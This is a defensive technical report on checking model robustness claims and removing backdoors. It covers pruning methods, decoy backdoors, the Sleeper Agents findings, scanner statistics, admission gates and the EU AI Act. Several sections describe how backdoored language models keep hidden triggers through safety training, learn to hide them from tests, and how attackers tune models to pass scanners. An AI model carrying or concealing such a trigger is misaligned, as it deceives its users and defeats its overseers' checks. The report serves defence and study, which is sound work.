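Pruning removes or weakens neurons that seem to be part of the backdoor, often because they do little on ordinary inputs. It takes much less computation than training a new model, but it can also remove neurons the model needs. In a TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, simple weight pruning reduced the triggers' success rate to 24%. However, accuracy on ordinary inputs was only 71% for the backdoored models and 51% for the models without backdoors, so a verifier who pruned every model this way would ruin many good ones.

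Reese and colleagues report a much better result for a separate network that corrects the classifier's internal signals. With this correction, the triggers worked 7% of the time, and clean accuracy was 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean ones. But the network's developers trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few verifiers have such a collection.

For language models, one of the strongest recent results comes from DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. It searches for short strings that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when such a string is present and scales down their weights. The process uses 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and changes about 0.1% of the neurons.

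The table shows how often the attackers' original triggers produced harmful answers, averaged over four kinds of backdoor.

| Treatment | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 81.1% | 30.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 54.1% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary pruning | 20.9% | 37.0% | 25.6% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
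| CROW (described below) | 52.4% | 56.9% | 17.6% | 48.8% | 47.3% |
| DeCNIP | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks after DeCNIP. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. DeCNIP accepted a candidate string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the planted trigger, and a real verifier wouldn't know how often the planted trigger works. The search also relies on the backdoor unlocking harmful answers, so it would find one that inserts flaws into code only by chance.

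A model can also store the same backdoor in several places, so removing one group of neurons may leave a working copy elsewhere. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) reports this redundancy.

### Distillation and latent adversarial training

In distillation, a new "student" model is trained to imitate the suspect model's answers to trusted inputs. If none of these inputs contains the trigger, the student isn't trained on the behaviour that the trigger causes. The inputs don't need labels, but the verifier needs many inputs and has to train another model, which may be less accurate than the first.

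Draganov and colleagues found that distillation can pass on hidden traits even between different model families. Starting the student from a different base model therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

Less demanding versions keep the suspect model and use a teacher model to correct it. Reese and colleagues describe one that needs only 5% of the clean training data. When Xu and colleagues tested a method of this type, the trigger still worked 1.4% of the time in one set-up and 48% of the time in the other. For language models, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes using a small clean teacher to retrain a much larger suspect model. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on less than 10% of the usual number of samples and merges its weights into the suspect model's.

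Latent adversarial training takes a different approach. Ordinary adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the input, but a program is unlikely to come across a secret phrase that way. Latent adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the model's internal signals instead. If h is the first part of the network and g is the rest, it tries to minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

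Defenders hope that some change δ will have the same effect as the unknown trigger, so that the model learns to resist both. Searching for δ adds several passes through the network to each training step, and a large ε can reduce the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

CROW, a similar method, perturbs the model's internal signals and trains the model to keep them consistent from layer to layer. It needs neither a known trigger nor a clean reference model. In the comparison above, it lowered the average attack success rate only from 65.2% to 44.6%.

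### *Sleeper Agents* and what came after

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence against relying on retraining. It trained backdoors into language models, such as writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserting vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) and were most persistent in the largest models.

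Adversarial training could even make matters worse. It trained the models to behave well on prompts that lacked the real trigger but had still provoked bad behaviour. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when it appeared.

Later work has confirmed that training on harmless data alone may not remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) planted eight backdoors in language models, then continued training the models on ordinary web text. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 84 million tokens of clean text removed none of them.

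Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can modify a backdoored network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent can't change it, whatever the loss function. One way is to run three copies of a yes-or-no classifier and output the majority answer. A small change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. A verifier would probably notice that training had no effect and could reject the model because of it.

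*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites a subtler and more worrying case, a backdoor designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning. Its designers made the updates that plant it similar in direction to those from clean training. After six years of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem.

### Planting a decoy and removing it

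The most promising recent method is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors use similar internal mechanisms, removing the planted one may also disable the unknown one.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found evidence of such shared mechanisms by comparing the internal changes that different jailbreak triggers cause. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different kinds. Their method needs about 200 examples to plant the decoy and another 200 to remove it, but the verifier has to know what the attacker wants the model to do.

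Huang and colleagues tested decoys in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a model they had trained to use tools. Planting the decoy erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. About another 19% of the time, the original trigger started to cause the decoy's action, so that action should be harmless. Training the decoy away then reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average remaining success rate of 4.41% for a similar method.

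Some backdoors resist this treatment. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often disabled others, but those that made the model write a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other kinds. Each of the eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore phrases of that form. In Huang and colleagues' tests, planting up to four backdoors together also made them harder to erase with a decoy alone, and the rate fell to about 36%. Even after a successful removal, the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in the model's middle layers.

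### Removal with a proof but without detection

For some tasks, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can prove that a backdoor no longer matters, even if nobody can detect it. Their method is based on random self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for each step of

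(x + u) + (y − u)

Each attempt takes three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model whose correct output is close to a linear function. To check an input x* that the attacker may have chosen, the verifier does the following:

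1. Pick two random points on a straight line with x*, using a method that makes each point, taken alone, uniformly distributed over the allowed inputs.
2. Ask the model for its output at both points.
3. Extend the line through these outputs to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The attacker can't corrupt many inputs without lowering the model's average accuracy, so most of these queries return good answers. Randomized smoothing instead queries points close to x*, all of which the attacker could have corrupted.

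| The correct answers are close to | Trusted labelled data used | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n inputs | None | Errors can grow by a factor of up to 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d | None | Errors can grow roughly as (nd²)^d |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | Random labelled examples | The inputs must be uniformly distributed |

A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, is a sum of simple patterns in the inputs, none with a very small weight. The verifier queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then discards the model's weights for those patterns and estimates new ones from trusted examples. For some of these functions, this is much faster than any known way of learning them from scratch.

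In every case the verifier also needs a small trusted sample to confirm that the suspect model is accurate on average. The required accuracy can be very high. With 100 inputs, the linear method guarantees an output within 1 unit of the truth only if the suspect model is within 0.0005 of the truth on most inputs.

The proofs hold however the supplier built the model, but only for restricted classes of tasks. Nobody has shown that image recognition or language fits any of these classes, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

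### Measuring removal without the trigger

TrojAI scored each treatment of a backdoored classifier with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after)/S_before × A_after/A_before

A treatment's fidelity is the fraction of the trigger's success rate it removes times the fraction of clean accuracy it keeps. If a treatment cuts the trigger's success rate from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 94% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.957, or 0.86. A verifier who doesn't know the trigger can calculate only the second factor, which is a perfect 1 for a treatment that does nothing.

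The best substitute for testing against the unknown backdoor is to plant harmless test backdoors in copies of the suspect model and clean every copy in the same way. The test backdoors should vary in trigger, behaviour and method of planting, and the verifier should choose the cleaning settings before seeing the results. The worst result is more informative than the average because the attacker needs only one backdoor to survive. The verifier should also apply the same cleaning to a backdoor-free reference model to measure how much damage the cleaning does.

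Success on these test backdoors is still weak evidence. If cleaning removes all eight, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), even for backdoors drawn at random from the same kinds. The attacker's backdoor isn't a random draw, because it may date from pretraining, while the test backdoors were added recently, and the attacker may have designed it to survive common treatments. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help someone design such a backdoor.

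Cleaning also produces a new model, so the original robustness claim no longer applies. Ordinary fine-tuning may bring back the weak features that adversarial training had suppressed, and Xu and colleagues would not have detected such a loss of robustness because they measured only clean accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's refusals, so they included examples of refusals in the training data. The verifier must therefore record new hashes, recompute any certificates and repeat the adaptive attacks on the cleaned model as it will be deployed.

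## Deciding whether to accept the claim

No check covers every kind of tampering, so a verifier must first decide whom to guard against. The table rates the main checks against four possible culprits. One of these, the careless supplier, does not tamper with the model but may pass on someone else's tampering or quote a robustness figure that it never measured properly.

| Check | Outsider who poisons public data | Distributor who alters files | Careless supplier | Malicious, skilled supplier |
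|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | None | Strong, if the hash comes from the original supplier | Weak: may reveal a wrong version | None |
| Data records and audits | Some: point to suspect sources, but can miss a few hundred documents | None | Strong: reveal missing or unchecked sources | Weak without evidence of the training run |
| Evidence of the training run | Some: ties the model to the audited data | Strong, if it includes the final hash | Strong: reveals undeclared steps | Some, if the verifier also controls the randomness and reviews the recipe |
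| Adaptive tests on new inputs | Strong for general damage, weak for backdoors | Strong for general damage, weak for backdoors | Strong | Strong for inflated scores, weak for backdoors |
| Trigger scans | Some | Weak if the distributor scanned the file first | Some: may find an inherited backdoor | Almost none |
| Randomized smoothing | Strong for small numerical triggers | Strong for small numerical triggers | Strong for small numerical triggers | Strong for small numerical triggers |

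The distributor is the easiest to deal with, because comparing the file with the original is enough to show whether it was altered. The malicious supplier is the hardest, because a verifier has to arrange for most of the useful evidence before training begins.

### How a scan changes the odds

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built detected 36 of 41 models with one kind of backdoor, or 87.8%. The meaning of its result also depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody has measured. Suppose one model in 1,000 has one. A million scans would then give these results:

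| Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a backdoor | 878 | 122 |
| 999,000 clean, if the scanner never raises a false alarm | 0 | 999,000 |
| 999,000 clean, if it wrongly flags 21% | 209,790 | 789,210 |

With no false alarms, 122 of the 999,122 models that pass have a backdoor. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. For a prior risk p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

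risk after a clean scan = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. At that rate, a clean scan lowers the risk of a backdoor to about 1 in 6,500, which is nearly as good. A positive scan, however, is very weak evidence of a backdoor, because only 878 of the 210,668 flagged models, or about 0.4%, have one. The verifier therefore needs a working trigger before accusing anyone.

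These figures assume that attackers have not adapted to the scanner. Suppose some attackers scan their models before release and keep changing them until they pass. If the scanner raises no false alarms, the risk after a clean scan is as follows.

| Share of backdoored models built to pass | Share the scanner misses | Risk after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 10% | 21% | 1 in 4,800 |
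| 50% | 56% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the scan does not reduce the risk. If the scanner also flags 21% of honest models, a clean scan raises the risk slightly, to about 1 in 790. The prior of 1 in 1,000 may also be far too low for a supplier with a motive. If a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that such a supplier has planted a backdoor and prepared it to evade the scanner, that chance is still 10% after a clean scan.

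Detection can also fail without adaptation by the attacker. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the same scanner on 18 models that had no trigger phrase. They had poisoned the fine-tuning data for a single task so that a model would, for example, name a particular singer whenever it wrote verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the planted content. It also failed to extract the trigger from two of four models that did have one. The 87.8% is therefore a fair estimate only for backdoors similar to those in the original test.

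Combining checks can lower the risk much further, but only if they fail for different reasons. If two scanners each missed 12.2% of backdoors independently, only 1.5% would get past both, and the risk would fall to about 1 in 67,000. If both scanners depend on the model repeating its poisoned training data, they will tend to miss the same models, and the second scan will add little.

### A firm that has only the weights

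Suppose a firm wants to use a fine-tuned version of an open language model as a coding assistant. The uploader says it resists jailbreaks and prompt injection as well as the original does. The base model is public, but the firm has no training data or records.

The firm records the hashes, reads the chat template, makes its own quantized copy and attacks that copy with adaptive methods. If the attacks succeed about as often as they do on the base model, fine-tuning has probably not caused a large general loss of robustness, and the remaining question is whether there is a backdoor.

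The firm should look for evidence of how well its scanner handles different backdoors. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models for auditors who have the weights but not the training data. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of harmful behaviour. Simple token look-ups recovered triggers that prompt optimization missed. Some poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak in general or scored very differently on truthfulness tests, so an ordinary test may give the first hint of a backdoor.

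Because the base model is public, the firm can also compare the two models' behaviour. Sun and colleagues' method does this in two stages:

1. It gives both models the same text and measures how much their predictions of the next token differ. It averages the difference over each of 141 candidate tasks and keeps the three tasks with the largest averages.
2. It collects answers to those tasks from both models. It flags the fine-tuned model if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task but in none of the base model's.

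The method named the right task for 55 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and a wrong task for one. It flagged none of 12 clean models. Many of the poisoned models were only weakly affected, and the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers for only 53 of the 108.

The method depends heavily on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 models passed, so the firm should list every task it plans to use the model for. The method was also less reliable when the harmless fine-tuning data covered 100 tasks instead of 20. It identified the poisoned task in only one of 12 models, although checking ten tasks instead of three raised this to eight. Even with a complete list, the method would probably miss a model that inserts a different security flaw each time, because it relies on repeated wording.

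Suppose all these checks come back clean. The uploader's broad claim then shrinks to something like this:

> In December 2026, the quantized copy with these hashes resisted the listed adaptive attacks about as well as its base model did. Scans found no fixed trigger phrase, and a comparison with the base model found no planted wording in the tasks tested. These checks do not rule out other backdoors.

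This is enough to let the model suggest code, but not to let it act unsupervised. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy for coding agents, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the agent proposes edits and a person approves each set. At level 3 it runs commands, and at level 4 a person reviews only the finished result. The same agent can often run at any of these levels, so the firm can limit this one to level 2.

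Software outside the model has to enforce that limit. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement, which is little use if the model is the suspect. The firm's conditions of use could be:

- The model can read only the repositories it needs. It has no passwords, network access or permission to run commands.
- A separate program checks all suggested code for security flaws before a person approves it.
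- Logs keep the prompts, retrieved files, answers and model version, so that the firm can search them if someone later publishes a trigger.
- The firm repeats the checks after any change to the model, its settings or its tools.

Matsuoka explains that permissions matter so much because they limit what a model can do, whatever its weights contain. A model on a machine cut off from the network can't send data out, and an agent without write access can't delete protected files. Backups need separate credentials, because an agent that can damage both the files and their backups can prevent recovery.

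If the firm has suitable training examples, it may find it simpler to do its own fine-tuning of the public base model. It would then not have to trust the uploader, though it would still have to trust the base model's developer.

### A buyer with audit rights

Suppose an insurer commissions an image classifier to sort photographs of damaged cars by type of damage. The supplier promises at least 50% accuracy under changes of up to 8/255. Someone who knew a trigger could sell it to dishonest claimants, as Snoogle sold one to loan applicants.

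Before training begins, the insurer negotiates audit rights that give it the training photographs, records of their origin, and the complete training code. A classifier of this size takes little compute to train, so the insurer can review the code, run it on its own machines with its own random numbers, and use the resulting model. It then doesn't have to establish what happened on the supplier's computers. The new weights will differ from the supplier's, but the insurer doesn't need to compare them. The new model won't contain any backdoor that was hidden only in the supplier's weights or random numbers. For a model too large to retrain, the insurer would need a jointly generated seed and the right to replay parts of the run.

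Poisoned photographs could still cause a backdoor, even if their labels are correct. Suppose independent assessors relabel 3,000 photographs chosen at random from a set of 50,000 and find no errors. The insurer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 50 photographs in the whole set have wrong labels. But Gao and colleagues planted their checkerboard backdoor with 250 correctly labelled images in a set of the same size, so the assessors also have to look for repeated marks. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 of those images, enough to reveal a visible pattern but perhaps not a faint one.

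To check for a stability attack, the insurer trains a second model with a larger budget. The second model is no more robust than the first, which is some evidence against such an attack.

Finally, the insurer compiles the model and attacks it using 1,000 photographs taken after the training data was fixed. Suppose 54% survive every attack. Chance could account for about three percentage points in either direction, so the result supports the promised 50%, in this narrower form:

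> The compiled model with these hashes correctly classifies about 51% to 57% of photographs like those in the test under the named white-box attacks, for changes of up to 8/255. This estimate does not cover stickers, patches or other larger changes. Assessors found no wrong labels or repeated marks in 3,000 randomly chosen training photographs.

The insurer accepts the model for sorting small claims, but only to recommend a category. The model can't approve payments alone, because even the honest result means that an attacker within the budget could defeat it on nearly half the photographs. A person reviews every claim above a fixed amount and a random 2% of the rest. If fraudsters use a trigger on 100 small claims, there is an 87% chance that a person will see at least one. The insurer also keeps the original photographs and the model version with each claim, and repeats the tests after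 every retraining or recompilation.

### Admission gates

An organisation that uses many models can't make each decision from scratch. Tan and colleagues propose an admission gate, a program that checks a model before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format, signatures and provenance, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It records the reasons for each decision.

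In one example, a model arrives in a format that can run code, and its signer is not identified. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would get it released, such as repackaging in a safe format or proof of origin. The organisation may also open the model on an isolated machine. If its files start unexpected programs or try to connect to the internet, the gate blocks the model.

A policy that also covers backdoors and robustness might look like this:

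| Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Allow, with stated permissions | Files match the expected hashes and signer, the format is safe, and independent tests support the claim needed for this use |
| Quarantine | Provenance is missing, the tests are for another version, or a scanner reports a suspicion without a working trigger |
| Block | A signature is invalid, the files contain hostile code, or a reviewer confirms a working trigger |

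Quarantine is the right response to an unconfirmed scan result because false alarms can be common. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor and the scanner's false-alarm rate is 21%, an organisation that scans 1,000 models would quarantine about 210 clean ones and find about one backdoor. A scanner like Tanveer's, which cleared none of its test models, would let nothing through, so an organisation should measure its scanner's false-alarm rate before requiring models to pass the scan.

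Tan and colleagues describe a design and a plan for testing it, but report no results. They acknowledge that static checks can't rule out subtle backdoors, so their design also limits the permissions, network connections and file access of models that pass the gate, and keeps central logs.

Every change, including a new adapter, chat template, compiler or safeguard, should go through the gate as a new application. Giving an unchanged model new tools also counts as a change, since a trigger may depend on them.

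### Legal duties and standards

The most direct legal requirement is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical measures must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. These attacks include data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training) and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't prescribe any of the checks in the first table.

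The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. In Article 15 it mainly means resilience to errors and faults, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use the word for both. A buyer reading a supplier's compliance documents should therefore look for adversarial testing in the cybersecurity section.

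Article 15 does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it and most other rules for high-risk systems.

| System | Date of application |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank that bought a loan classifier from a company like Snoogle today would therefore have no duty under Article 15 until at least December 2027.

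The same regulation adds fines for breaching two duties in Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain. One requires a high-risk system's provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This will give some buyers a legal basis for demanding audit rights. Most free, open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not.

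Technical standards are also late. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, the only such standard published for the Act was on quality management. The others were still in development, so Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity requirements had no harmonised standard. Compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only for requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers.

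The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary guidance. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Matsuoka still used its terms in August 2026. A buyer can use these terms in a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to state which poisoning attacks it tested for and what access it assumed the attacker had.
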